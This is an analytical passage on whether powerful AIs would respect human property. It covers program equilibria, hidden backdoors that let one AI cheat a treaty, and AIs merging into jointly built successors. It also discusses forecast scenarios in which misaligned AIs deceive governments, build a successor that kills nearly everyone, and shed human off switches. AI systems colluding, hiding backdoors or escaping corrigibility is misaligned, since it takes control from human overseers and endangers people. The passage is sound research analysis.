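DUPOC and the simulating program both cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although they would get 3 by defecting. Filan found this rather sad. An agent that always acted this way would cooperate even with an object that couldn't defect, such as a rock labeled "cooperate".

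Oesterheld was less sure that cooperating with the program that always cooperates was a mistake. Its owner might have been able to submit other programs, and one of those might check how A treats the program that always cooperates before deciding how to treat A. In that case A would do better to cooperate. Whether A should exploit something that can't retaliate therefore depends on whether anyone who can retaliate is watching. Defenders of the property-security argument say the same about robbing H.

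But A and B could write less generous programs. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore takes advantage of programs that never punish defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that a version with a limit on proof length does the same. Whether two copies of that version cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.

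### Many stable deals

Tennenholtz also proved which outcomes program equilibria can produce, a type of result game theorists call a folk theorem. An outcome can be stable if and only if the players' programs can bring it about and it gives each player at least as much as that player could get if all the others tried to hold its payoff down.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the floor is 0. Equal cooperation is well above that, but so are many unequal deals. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. If B is the one who always cooperates, the payoffs are as follows.

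| How often A cooperates | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 2 |
| 60% of the time | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| One third of the time | 2.67 | 0 |

A's program can enforce the second deal by defecting against any program except the one A has told B to submit. B complies because 0.8 is better than 0. The outcome of the ordinary game is also stable, because if both programs always defect, neither player gains by switching alone.

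The theory does not predict which deal A and B will strike. If A's program accepts only the deal that gives A 2.4, and B's accepts only the one that gives B 2.4, they both defect and get 0. Reading each other's code can ensure that A and B keep a bargain, but they still have to reach one, and for that they would probably need a focal point, such as an even split.

The same applies to H. If A and B can easily overpower H, H's floor is close to nothing. An arrangement in which everyone respects H's 10 units can be stable, and so can one in which A and B divide them between themselves. The folk theorem is therefore consistent with both Assadi's and Yudkowsky's guesses about which arrangement AIs would settle on.

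### Changes that the other side cannot see

These results assume that each program reads the other's real code in full. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when a program has less information. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program the other player might have submitted.

Reading code provably makes no difference if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

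Suppose A and B are cooperating, and A replaces its program with one that looks the same to B but defects. B's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and A gets 3 instead of 2. B can do the same, so cooperation isn't stable.

Duclaux and colleagues describe a player who can only test the other's program on a set of sample inputs. The other player can change what the program does on any other input, so testing deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction. The undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed would also hide what a program does on some inputs. If A could plant one in its weights that activated when B's factories were unguarded, B could read all of the weights without learning what A would do then.

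The theorem covers only equilibria in which each player settles on one program, so it leaves out those in which players choose among several at random. It also assumes that a change can always be hidden, so it does not apply if an inspector can catch even some changes. Finally, it concerns a single game, and A and B might still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again.

### How much the programs have to see

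To study the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight programs and the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1. Four were DUPOC, CUPOD, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. The other four base their move on how the opponent would treat certain test programs. One of them, for instance, simulates its opponent against the program that always cooperates and copies the opponent's move.

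The researchers varied two things, transparency and caution. Transparency ran from 0, where a program got no information about which of the eight it faced, to 1, where the information identified its opponent with certainty. Caution was the probability a program required before cooperating. At a caution level of 0.8, it cooperated only if it calculated at least an 80 percent chance that its opponent was a program it would choose to cooperate with. The researchers also used two kinds of clue about the opponent, one based on behaviour and one based on code. Programs were hard to tell apart if they acted alike under the first kind, or had similar code under the second.

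For each combination, Duclaux and colleagues calculated all the equilibria. They also simulated populations that began as random mixtures of the eight programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. At each caution level of 0.5 or higher, full cooperation became possible once transparency reached a certain level and remained possible above it.

| Caution | Transparency needed, behavioural clues | Transparency needed, clues from code |
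|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every simulated population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation, while those below it nearly always ended in mutual defection. The only exceptions were in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural clues, where populations cycled and both players cooperated only about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, although populations above the threshold never settled there.

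The thresholds also depend on whether DUPOC can prove that another program's search has failed, which it sometimes needs to do. Nobody knows whether such a proof can be short enough for DUPOC to find, and the results in the table are based on the assumption that it can't. If it can, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears at some low levels of transparency and then disappears again. With full transparency, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation when DUPOC was assumed unable to find the proof, and 959 did when it was assumed able to.

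On the first assumption, the program that always cooperates survived to the end in 962 of the 1,000 populations with full transparency, and the program that judges others by how they treat it survived in 985. This is less encouraging for H than it looks, because on that assumption none of the eight programs both exploited unconditional cooperators and achieved mutual cooperation with DUPOC, and A and B would presumably want a program that did both.

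The thresholds are probably a poor guide to real treaties, because the clues were vague but not deceptive, and no program could alter its code to resemble a more trustworthy one. The last row of the table may be the most relevant, since an AI that stood to lose everything would want to be very sure before making itself vulnerable.

### Language models that read and write code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that feeding one neural network's weights into another is impractical, because the weights have no structure that the second network could interpret as behaviour. They propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which language models read and revise. No method can verify every possible program, but a language model can often work out roughly what a given program does. The agents in their tests had to coordinate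 on tasks such as gathering food on a grid, so the results provide little evidence about whether the approach works when both sides are tempted to cheat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well language models understand such code. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, removed the comments, and in some versions also replaced informative names with meaningless ones. They asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated, then ran the program to check the answer.

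The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 88 percent of the programs correctly when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Current models would presumably score higher, but the test was also fairly easy. The programs were not written to mislead anyone, and the models were asked only how each program treated the friendliest possible opponent.

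Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, write programs and play them against each other. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for each coin of its own colour it collects and loses 2 for each one the other player takes. Each match lasted ten rounds of programming, and before writing a new program, an agent could study its opponent's program from the previous round. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive wherever it helped.

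Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses more often than the other types, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Every type generally scored highest against the cooperative agents, though those agents lost only a moderate amount to exploitation.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate which types would spread over time. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score replaced both other types. Deception brought no great advantage in these games, but a population of deceptive agents was stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as was a population of cooperative ones.

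Reading code may not explain much of the cooperation. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved toward simple programs like tit for tat, which need only the history of play. The deceptive agents also had to hand over their real code every time, which an AI planning a robbery would try to avoid.

### Replacing the program later

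The stability of a program equilibrium depends on each player running the program it submitted. In practice, AI A might show B one program and then run another. A could then change its program in any way without B seeing it. If B could do the same, the theorem about hidden changes would apply, and a single Prisoner's Dilemma would end in mutual defection.

In ordinary trade, repetition provides a remedy. Suppose A and B exchange goods every day, and A switches to a program that keeps B's goods and sends none. B notices that evening and stops cooperating. A gets 3 instead of 2 that day, then loses 2 on every later day they would have traded, so the switch isn't worthwhile unless A expects the trade to end very soon. But B doesn't need to read A's code to detect the switch, because B can see that the goods didn't arrive.

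Repeated interaction does not protect B if A can seize B's factories and leave B unable to retaliate. B would have to detect A's new program before the attack succeeded, and checking A's code once a day would be too slow to stop an attack that took an hour.

A might also have innocent reasons to change its program, such as fixing a mistake or becoming more capable. CliqueBot would stop cooperating with A after any correction. DUPOC could accept a new version, but only after finding a new proof about it, and B would be relying on an outdated proof until then. A treaty that banned all changes would prevent A from improving, which would put it at a serious disadvantage if it had ambitious rivals.

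Human institutions have a partial answer to this problem. Critch and colleagues compare program games to two companies that inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. Each company already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. The statement works because each company's policies and culture lead it to act on the prediction. Critch and colleagues stress that the statement isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement. A company usually can't change its policies and culture overnight, because it has to persuade directors and staff and often has to follow procedures that a court would enforce.

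An AI might be able to rewrite itself in seconds without persuading anyone. To rely on A's program, B would need something that prevented A from replacing it. A smart contract can do this for money on a ledger, and a guarded machine might do it for a program that has to stay on that machine. If the agreement covered A's factories and weapons, the program would have to control them in A's place, and A would have to be unable to take them back.

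## Merged utility functions and jointly built successors

Deposits, proofs and programs that read each other's code all leave A and B as separate owners, each with something the other might want to take. If A and B merge instead, they agree on one compromise goal and use every factory and chip that either of them owned to pursue it. Neither then has a separate claim that the other could violate, so there is nothing between them for property law to protect.

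A and B could each replace its own goal with the compromise, which would leave two machines with the same goal. Or they could design a successor that pursues the compromise, hand it everything they own and shut down. Some writers call such deals values handshakes. *Values handshakes* quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips meets one from the Andromeda galaxy whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. A war could wipe out either of them. Even the winner would have spent resources on weapons and might be too weak to resist a third party.

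### Harsanyi's theorem

A successor needs some way to weigh what A wants against what B wants. The usual tool is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, so that an agent prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to find these numbers from an agent's choices. Suppose you like bananas best and coconuts least, and these score 1 and 0. If you would be equally happy with a strawberry or a coin toss between a banana and a coconut, a strawberry is worth 0.5 to you. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so 0.5 on A's scale doesn't mean the same as 0.5 on B's.

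In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a compromise goal has to be a weighted sum of the individual utility functions. The assumptions are:

- A and B each choose between gambles by expected utility, which is the average just described.
- The merged agent does so too.
- If A and B both consider one gamble at least as good as another, so does the merged agent, and if one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the merged agent.
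- A and B agree on the probabilities.

To illustrate the proof, suppose A wants a telescope and B wants a particle accelerator, and compare two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Both get their wish | Neither does |
| Second gamble | Only A does | Only B does |

Either gamble gives A an even chance of its telescope and B an even chance of its accelerator. Neither agent prefers one gamble to the other, so the merged agent can't either. Let the merged agent's utility be 0 when neither gets its wish. The first gamble is then worth half of "both", and the second is worth half of "only A" plus half of "only B", so "both" must be worth "only A" plus "only B". When a choice makes no difference to B, the merged agent must rank gambles as A does, so its utility for "only A" is A's own utility multiplied by some constant. The same is true for B. The merged agent's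 utility is therefore a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities.

Some philosophers accept the third assumption for outcomes that are certain but not for gambles, and others reject expected utility altogether. These objections matter less for two AIs making a deal than for ethics, because A and B only want a successor that won't pass over an option they would both have preferred, whether or not the compromise is morally right. Small errors in building the successor also do little harm. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if a merged agent breaks the third assumption by at most a small amount, its utility function is still within half that amount of a weighted sum.

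But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. A and B have to bargain over those.

### Splitting 100 units

Suppose A holds 60 units of property and B holds 40. If they fight, the war destroys a fifth of the total, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning the remaining 80. A can then expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units from fighting, and B can expect 32. Merging saves the 20 units the war would have destroyed. If they split those equally, each gets 10 more than it could expect from fighting, so A gets 58 and B gets 42.

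A ends up with less than the 60 units it started with because it would lose an average of 12 units in a war, while B would lose only 8, so A has to accept slightly worse terms. If general law already protected A's 60 units, A would reject this merger unless it brought some other benefit, such as no longer having to spend resources guarding against B. So AIs have less reason to merge when the law works well.

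The parties also need not split the savings equally. A gains from any share above 48 and B from any share above 32, so A's share could be anywhere between 48 and 68. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that the parties should divide the total in proportion to each side's chance of winning, which would give A 60 and B 40.

Suppose A and B agree that their successor will spend 58 units on A's goals and 42 on B's. Giving it those numbers as weights may not produce that split, because the split also depends on how much A and B value each additional unit.

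If each side's utility is the logarithm of the units spent on its goals, doubling those units adds the same amount of utility however many there were to begin with. The successor then maximises 0.58 × log(*x*) + 0.42 × log(100 − *x*), where *x* is the number of units it spends on A's goals. With natural logarithms, one more unit for A adds about 0.58/*x* to this total, and one more unit for B adds about 0.42/(100 − *x*). These are equal when *x* is 58, since 0.58/58 and 0.42/42 are both 0.01. The successor therefore can't improve on 58 units for A and 42 for B by moving units between them.

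Now suppose utility is the number of units, so that the millionth paperclip is as good as the first. The successor maximises 0.58*x* + 0.42(100 − *x*), which equals 42 + 0.16*x*. This rises with *x*, so the successor spends all 100 units on A's goals and nothing on B's.

| Utility of *x* units | Weights for A and B | Units spent on each side's goals |
|---|---|---|
| log(*x*) | 0.58 and 0.42 | 58 and 42 |
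| √*x* | about 0.54 and 0.46 | 58 and 42 |
| *x* | 0.58 and 0.42 | 100 and 0 |
| *x* | 0.5 and 0.5 | Every division scores the same |

B could insist on a constraint that the successor spend at least 42 units on B's goals. Or A and B could use a lottery, in which the successor pursues only A's goals with probability 0.58 and only B's with probability 0.42. With equal weights, the lottery scores as well as any division, so it is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, but A and B have to specify it separately because the weights alone don't determine the choice.

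Some agents would prefer the lottery. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half of all the matter in the universe would be worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole, so it would rather have an even chance of getting all of it. But it would do better to hold a lottery with its rival than to fight, because a lottery destroys nothing.

A merger can also benefit both sides beyond sparing them the damage of a war. In another of Tomasik's examples, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to remove most of them because of the suffering they contain. If the two sides fought with equal chances of winning, each could expect 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. But if the ecologists care most about big, majestic animals, the welfarists could start by getting rid of insects, and each side might get 60.

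### Weights that shift with events

The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because A and B may disagree about the probabilities. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes a result that Philippe Mongin published in 1995. If the members of a group have different beliefs and different utility functions, and the group has to maximise expected utility with a single set of beliefs, the third assumption forces it to adopt one member's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

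Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows how two parties can build a machine together even if their beliefs differ. The machine judges each party's interests by that party's own predictions, rather than by a single set of beliefs. Over time, it gives more weight to the interests of whichever party has predicted better.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. A robot can give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts it in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which is a bet on the colour. The paper proves that no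 robot with fixed weights can match it.

The rule is to multiply each side's starting weight by the probability that side gave to what actually happened. Suppose A and B have logarithmic utilities and starting weights of 0.58 and 0.42, and their successor has 100 units to spend. A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that fusion power will be cheap within a year, and B thinks there is a 30 percent chance. If it is cheap, the products are 0.522 and 0.126, and the successor spends about 81 units on A's goals. If it isn't, the products are 0.058 and 0.294, and the successor spends only about 16 on them. By their own estimates, A expects an average of 74 units and B expects 64. Both are happy to sign, although their estimates can't both be right because they add up to more than 100 units.

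If A won ten bets in a row on these terms, B's share would fall to about a thousandth of a unit. Critch and Russell warn that a deal of this kind lasts only if the parties stay willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. That would be a serious problem if B still existed and had an army, but after a full merger neither party exists separately to back out.

Critch and Russell assume that each side knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. AIs that could examine each other's evidence might agree about most things, and then the weights would barely change.

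### Handing over the keys

In 2009 Dai described a procedure for merging, which he called secure joint construction. He built on Tim Freeman's idea that an AI could prove what code it runs by letting another AI watch its replacement being built.

1. A proposes a decision procedure for the successor. B makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree.
2. They build the successor together, and each monitors the work to make sure that the machine really follows the agreed procedure.
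3. Each transfers all its resources to the successor and shuts down.

The third step looks dangerous because A could hand over everything and then find that B had kept its own property. Dai's solution was to program the successor to act exactly as A would have if only A hands over its resources, and exactly as B would have if only B does. The successor pursues the compromise only after both have transferred their resources.

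Suppose A and B will fight if the merger fails. If B hands over its property, A gets 58 by doing the same and can expect only 48 by holding back. If B holds back, A can expect 48 either way, because a successor with A's goals and A's 60 units is as good for A as A itself. A therefore never does worse by transferring its property. The same is true of B, which gets 42 if both transfer and can expect 32 otherwise. Dai stressed that the aim was to remove the need for courts but not the need for bargaining.

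But the successor has to know what it ought to receive. If B secretly kept 5 units and handed over 35, the successor would have 95 and would spend 42 percent of them, or 39.9, on B's goals. Together with the hidden 5, that would give B's goals 44.9 units instead of 42. Some property is also hard to transfer. A licence, or a right against someone outside the deal, may be worthless unless other people accept the successor as the new owner.

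A and B could transfer their property to the successor in stages. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes what happens if one side breaks such a deal when the handover is 30 percent complete. That side has to fight all of its rival's machines and the 30 percent of its own that now run the successor. In the running example, A would have 42 units left against 58. The early stages are riskier for B, because A holds more than B and the successor combined until a sixth of the handover is complete. B might therefore ask A to go first.

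### A third AI that enforces a treaty

If A and B prefer not to shut down, they could instead build a third AI whose only job is to enforce a treaty between them. *AI 2027* mentions both possibilities but depicts a full merger. An American AI and a Chinese one, both with goals that their makers never intended, jointly design a successor called Consensus-1. It pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, though governments believe that it wants both nations to flourish. It has no rival left, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

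*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, uses the weaker form. Three AIs agree to divide space among themselves. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3, which acts for the United States and its allies, gets the other 25 percent. They design a Consensus-1 to enforce the split, and all three continue to exist. The scenario compares this to people who fear theft by their neighbours accepting a government stronger than any of them. A commenter on the scenario pointed out that this Consensus-1 would work much like property law, using a robot police force to stop anyone who took more than their share.

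So the weaker form preserves property. A and B still own separate units, and each needs protection from the other. Unlike general law, the treaty protects only the owners it names. Humans get something in the second story only because Elara-3 was at the negotiations.

An enforcer also has to be strong enough to do its job. Suppose A and B own 58 and 42 units and each gives the same fraction to the enforcer. Each must give up about 14 percent for the enforcer and B together to have more than A, and about 37 percent for the enforcer alone to have more than A. This wastes less than the deposits of 60 units that A and B might need under a smart contract, because the enforcer's machines could do useful work when there is no war to prevent.

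The transition is difficult in the scenario. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs want new chips that can't run anything else. These take nearly a year to make. Until they are ready, governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 percent of the computing power available for AI and cutting the fast cables between many of the remaining chips. Even at the end, the three AIs aren't entirely sure that they have given Consensus-1 the right goals.

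These are stories, so they can't show that any of this would work. The second story's main author tried an ending without Consensus-1 and ran into problems, but wasn't sure whether the problems reflected something about the world or just a lack of imagination.

### Goals that are hard to find

Present-day AIs are neural networks. Nobody can find a network's utility function by inspecting it, and it may not have one. If A's goals are a mix of habits that vary with the situation, A can't tell the successor what to maximise on its behalf.

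Averaging the two networks' internal weights (which are unrelated to the bargaining weights) doesn't average the networks' goals. A tiny network with two neurons shows why. Each neuron multiplies the input by a number, replaces the result with 0 if it is negative, and then multiplies it by a second number. The network adds the two results.

| | First neuron multiplies by | Second neuron multiplies by | Output for input 5 |
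|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1, then 1 | −1, then −1 | 5 |
| Network 2 | −1, then −1 | 1, then 1 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

Both networks return whatever number they receive. They differ only in the order of their neurons, yet averaging their weights produces a network that returns 0 for every input. Averaging can work better for models that started as copies of the same network, but it still gives A and B no assurance about which goals the result will have.

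Dai suggested averaging the outputs instead. A and B would each isolate the part of its network that rates how good an outcome is, and the successor would choose the plan with the highest weighted average of the two scores. A and B would first have to agree on a common scale, because if A's scores ran from 0 to 1,000 and B's from 0 to 1, B's would hardly count. A powerful successor might also find strange plans that one of the networks scored highly by mistake.

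Dai expects AIs that can't separate their goals from the rest of their networks to lose out to AIs that can, because those AIs will be able to merge. He also thinks that AIs that improve themselves will probably end up with explicit goals, which are harder for others to manipulate. That may well be true eventually, but it doesn't help two AIs that want to make a deal before then. They could still negotiate over a successor's values without writing down a utility function, though it would be harder to tell whether the successor has the values they agreed on.

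In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 can't work out which of its many drives are its real goals, so it builds a successor whose one aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later. An AI in that position would have good reason to keep existing, since nothing else could specify what it wanted, so it would probably prefer a treaty to a merger.

Merging should also be easier for AIs with simple goals, which Dai considers bad news for humans. A and B could check fairly easily that a successor wanted paperclips and staples in agreed proportions, but an AI that cared about human welfare would have far more to specify.

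### Failed bargains and hidden flaws

Even AIs with clear goals might not agree on the weights. As Fearon pointed out, rivals have reason to exaggerate their strength. Here A would gain 16 units by convincing B that A's chance of winning a war was 0.8 instead of 0.6.

Honest mistakes can be worse. If A believes its chance of winning is 0.8 and B believes its own is 0.5, A won't accept less than 64 and B won't accept less than 40. That adds up to 104, but they own only 100. They can't easily settle the question with a bet like Alice and Bob's, because they would have to fight the war to find out who was right.

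Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the deal between the American and Chinese AIs implausible, partly because one is much more powerful than the other and the negotiations would be full of friction. Dai thinks AIs able to inspect their own utility functions could feed them into a formula for fair division. But each AI would still want to choose the formula that suited it and to misreport the inputs.

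An AI that is easy to frighten also gets a worse deal. In the 2026 scenario, Deep-2 and Agent-4 would probably lose a war, yet they get three quarters of space because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. An AI that cared about people could get a smaller weight in a merged utility function for the same reason.

B also has to worry that A has hidden a flaw in the successor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a builder can plant an undetectable backdoor in some kinds of network. This is more dangerous in a merger than in ordinary trade, because B hands over everything and then shuts down, so it can't retaliate.

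Still, B doesn't need to be certain that the successor has no hidden flaw. Suppose B cares only about its average number of units, and that a flaw would leave its goals with nothing. Merging is better than fighting as long as the chance of a flaw is below 10/42, or about 24 percent. If general law already protects B's 40 units, the merger offers B only 2 more, and the chance must be below 2/42, or about 5 percent. AIs might therefore accept a riskier successor if they would otherwise fight than if the law already protected them.

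The successor could also be flawed by accident. Gatlen argues that AIs may fear their own direct successors, because an AI that can't be sure of passing on its goals has reason to delay its replacement. The natural reply, given in *AI 2027*, is that once AIs can reliably make a successor follow any written specification, they can make it follow a treaty. Merging therefore depends on the same unsolved problem that humans face with AIs. Tomasik doubts that goals can stay fixed for billions of years in a machine that keeps learning, which would worry A and B even if they trusted each other completely.

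### AIs that people can switch off

Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they let people shut them down or change their goals. As Dai warned, corrigible AIs may be unable to merge with AIs that aren't.

Suppose A is corrigible and B is not. If their successor keeps A's off switch, the people who hold it can also shut down everything that works toward B's goals. If B thought there was a 25 percent chance that they would use it, B's 42 units would be worth only 31.5 on average, and it would rather fight for 32. If the successor has no switch, A has helped to build something far more powerful than itself that its overseers can't control, which a corrigible AI isn't supposed to do.

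Two corrigible AIs can run into a similar problem if they answer to different people. An American AI and a Chinese one might build a successor that shuts down only if both governments agree. But each government would then lose the power to shut the AI down unilaterally, which it might consider the whole point of an off switch.

Corrigible AIs won't necessarily lose out. Merging may be too difficult or too risky to give anyone much of an advantage. Two AIs that answered to the same people could also merge with those people's permission, and the successor could inherit the switch. But if merging proves valuable, companies and governments will be under pressure to remove a safeguard that stops their AIs from merging.

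A treaty would be easier to reconcile with human control, because A could remain a separate AI with its off switch intact. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 reports the negotiations to the White House, which approves the deal. A's overseers might still order A to break the treaty, so B would want an enforcer that they couldn't switch off. The overseers would keep control of A but would have to live alongside a more powerful AI that they didn't control.

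## What general law does that private agreements do not

Two AIs can bind each other in several ways, but none of these binds an AI that has agreed to nothing. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between contract and property. If you pay a builder to mend your roof, only the builder owes you a mended roof. But if you own the house, everyone has a duty to keep out of it, including strangers and people not yet born.

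The third premise of the substitution argument is that the AIs' device does not depend on general law. This is harder to defend than it looks, because a pact with A can protect B's factories from A, but B also needs protection from everyone else.

### Newcomers

Suppose a company switches on a new AI, C, that is strong enough to threaten B. A and B could sign a pact with C, defend each other against C, or try to stop anyone from building such AIs without their permission.

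Separate pacts between every pair of AIs would soon become unmanageable. Ten AIs would need 45 pacts, and 1,000 would need 499,500. With a single treaty open to newcomers, a newcomer, C, would have to sign only once. But if C owns nothing, it has little reason to sign, because it would give up the chance to steal and get no protection it could use. Suppose C could expect to gain 6 units by raiding B. A and B might pay C 6 units to sign, but then anyone who could build an AI would have a reason to build more of them to collect the same payment, and seventeen such payments would exceed everything A and B own.

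C might sign without being paid if it expected to earn property of its own, or if A and B refused to trade with anyone outside the treaty. That seems more promising, though it wouldn't work on a newcomer that expected its makers to switch it off before it could own much.

A and B can agree to joint defence without C's signature, each promising to fight anyone who attacks the other. Suppose A holds 60 units, B 40 and C 50, and this time strength matches wealth. C could beat B but not A and B together. If C could take B's 40 units intact, it would have 90 and might attack A next, so A has good reason to help B. But if the war between B and C would destroy 40 of their combined 90 units, the winner would have 50, less than A's 60. A might then prefer to wait and deal with the weakened survivor.

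Since this is a promise from A to B, their private devices might be able to enforce it. An enforcer they built together could send machines to defend B even if A no longer wanted to help. A and B could thus create a right against everyone from promises to each other. Grace similarly explains law as a large group's advance commitment to side with the victim.

A and B could also try to ensure that every new AI accepted the treaty before anyone switched it on. They would have to find every collection of chips large enough to run a dangerous AI and inspect how it was being used. Humans own most of those chips today, so A and B would be imposing a rule on people who had never agreed to it and using force against those who disobeyed, which is much closer to government than to contract. Enforcing the rule could also give A and B a reason to seize chip factories and data centres from humans, even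 if they had no use for the extra wealth.

### When an alliance becomes a law

An alliance between A and B protects only its own members, but a treaty with many members might come to protect the weak as well as the strong. Suppose 100 AIs have joined the treaty, and a thief takes 2 units from D, the poorest of them. The other members would have to use 5 units to recover the 2. They would let the thief go if they considered only this theft, but they might pursue the thief anyway so that nobody thinks poor members are easy targets. States do this too when they spend more on catching a burglar than the burglar took.

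At that point the AIs would have public rules, a coalition to enforce them, and protection that didn't depend on the owner's strength, which together amount to general law. AIs could perhaps do without today's courts and police, but it is hard to see how a large and growing population of them could do without something that did the same job.

This is a real problem for the third premise, but it doesn't make H safe. The members could protect D's 2 units and ignore H's 10 by defining "owner" to include only AIs. They couldn't justify this by the expense, because H's property might cost no more to defend than D's. The definition might be awkward to apply, however, because they would have to rule on a company that humans own and AIs run, and on an AI that manages savings for H.

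### Land, power plants and chips

A ledger can't prevent a physical seizure, so somebody has to guard the power plant, and owners need far fewer resources for this if they share guards. Suppose ten AIs own 10 units each, and guards worth 4 units can keep out any single attacker. If every AI keeps its own guards, they tie up 40 of their 100 units. A shared force worth 8 units could deal with two attacks at once and would take 0.8 units from each AI. But whoever commanded that force could turn it against the owners, so they would need rules about its use and some way to settle disputes over those rules.

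Engineers can make some property useless to a thief. In Szabo's example, a car starts only for the holder of the right key, and a manufacturer could design chips the same way. If B then seized A's chips, it would have only scrap. This might protect chips better than any deposit. However, a thief who has stolen a chip has plenty of time to take the lock apart, and no comparable lock exists for land, copper or sunlight. Locks also don't help if B only wants to destroy what A has.

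Even owners of purely digital property sometimes turn to a court. After a theft on 29 October 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance said it had obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi. According to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*, the order targets unidentified thieves, and Binance keeps a list of 26,000 addresses linked to the theft. Binance had no contract with the thieves that it could enforce. A court order can also apply to people who had nothing to do with the theft, such as the owners of another exchange where the thieves try to cash out. It is too early to say how much Binance will recover this way.

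### Who decides what the ledger says

Some of the money was recovered without a court. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used its emergency powers to recover $30 million linked to the Binance theft.

The best-known intervention of this kind was in 2016 and involved The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Anyone who wanted money from the fund submitted a proposal as a smart contract, and the shareholders voted on it. On 17 June somebody exploited a flaw in the fund's code and began withdrawing its money. The code allowed the withdrawals, so on a strict view of smart contracts the money now belonged to the attacker.

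Most of Ethereum's users took a different view. Developers wrote a version of the software that would move the money to a recovery contract, where investors could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether, Ethereum's currency. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, Wilcke (2016) said that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. A poll of users would set the default option in the main software, but anyone running it could choose the other option. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) puts the vote for the change at 87.28 percent.

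The change took effect on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether. Ethereum's co-founder, Buterin, reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85 percent of miners, who ran the computers that added transactions to the ledger, were using the new version. According to *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), some of the others were outraged because code was supposed to be law. They kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, which still exists.

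The attacker's claim to the money therefore depended on other people's willingness to keep running the code that recognised it. Ethereum's users in effect acted as a court, without a judge or any written law. This worked out well for the investors, who had lost an enormous sum, but somebody who lost 10 units could hardly expect the whole network to vote on it.

Large networks rarely overrule their own records, but Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Defining DLT Immutability*, argue that blockchains in general do so more often than people think. They interviewed seven people who help to run Cosmos, a family of linked blockchains. One recalled a vote to take tokens from an account because its owner had too much voting power. This person thought the vote was wrong but accepted that the majority decides. The collective power that returned the DAO investors' money can also be used to take people's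 property.

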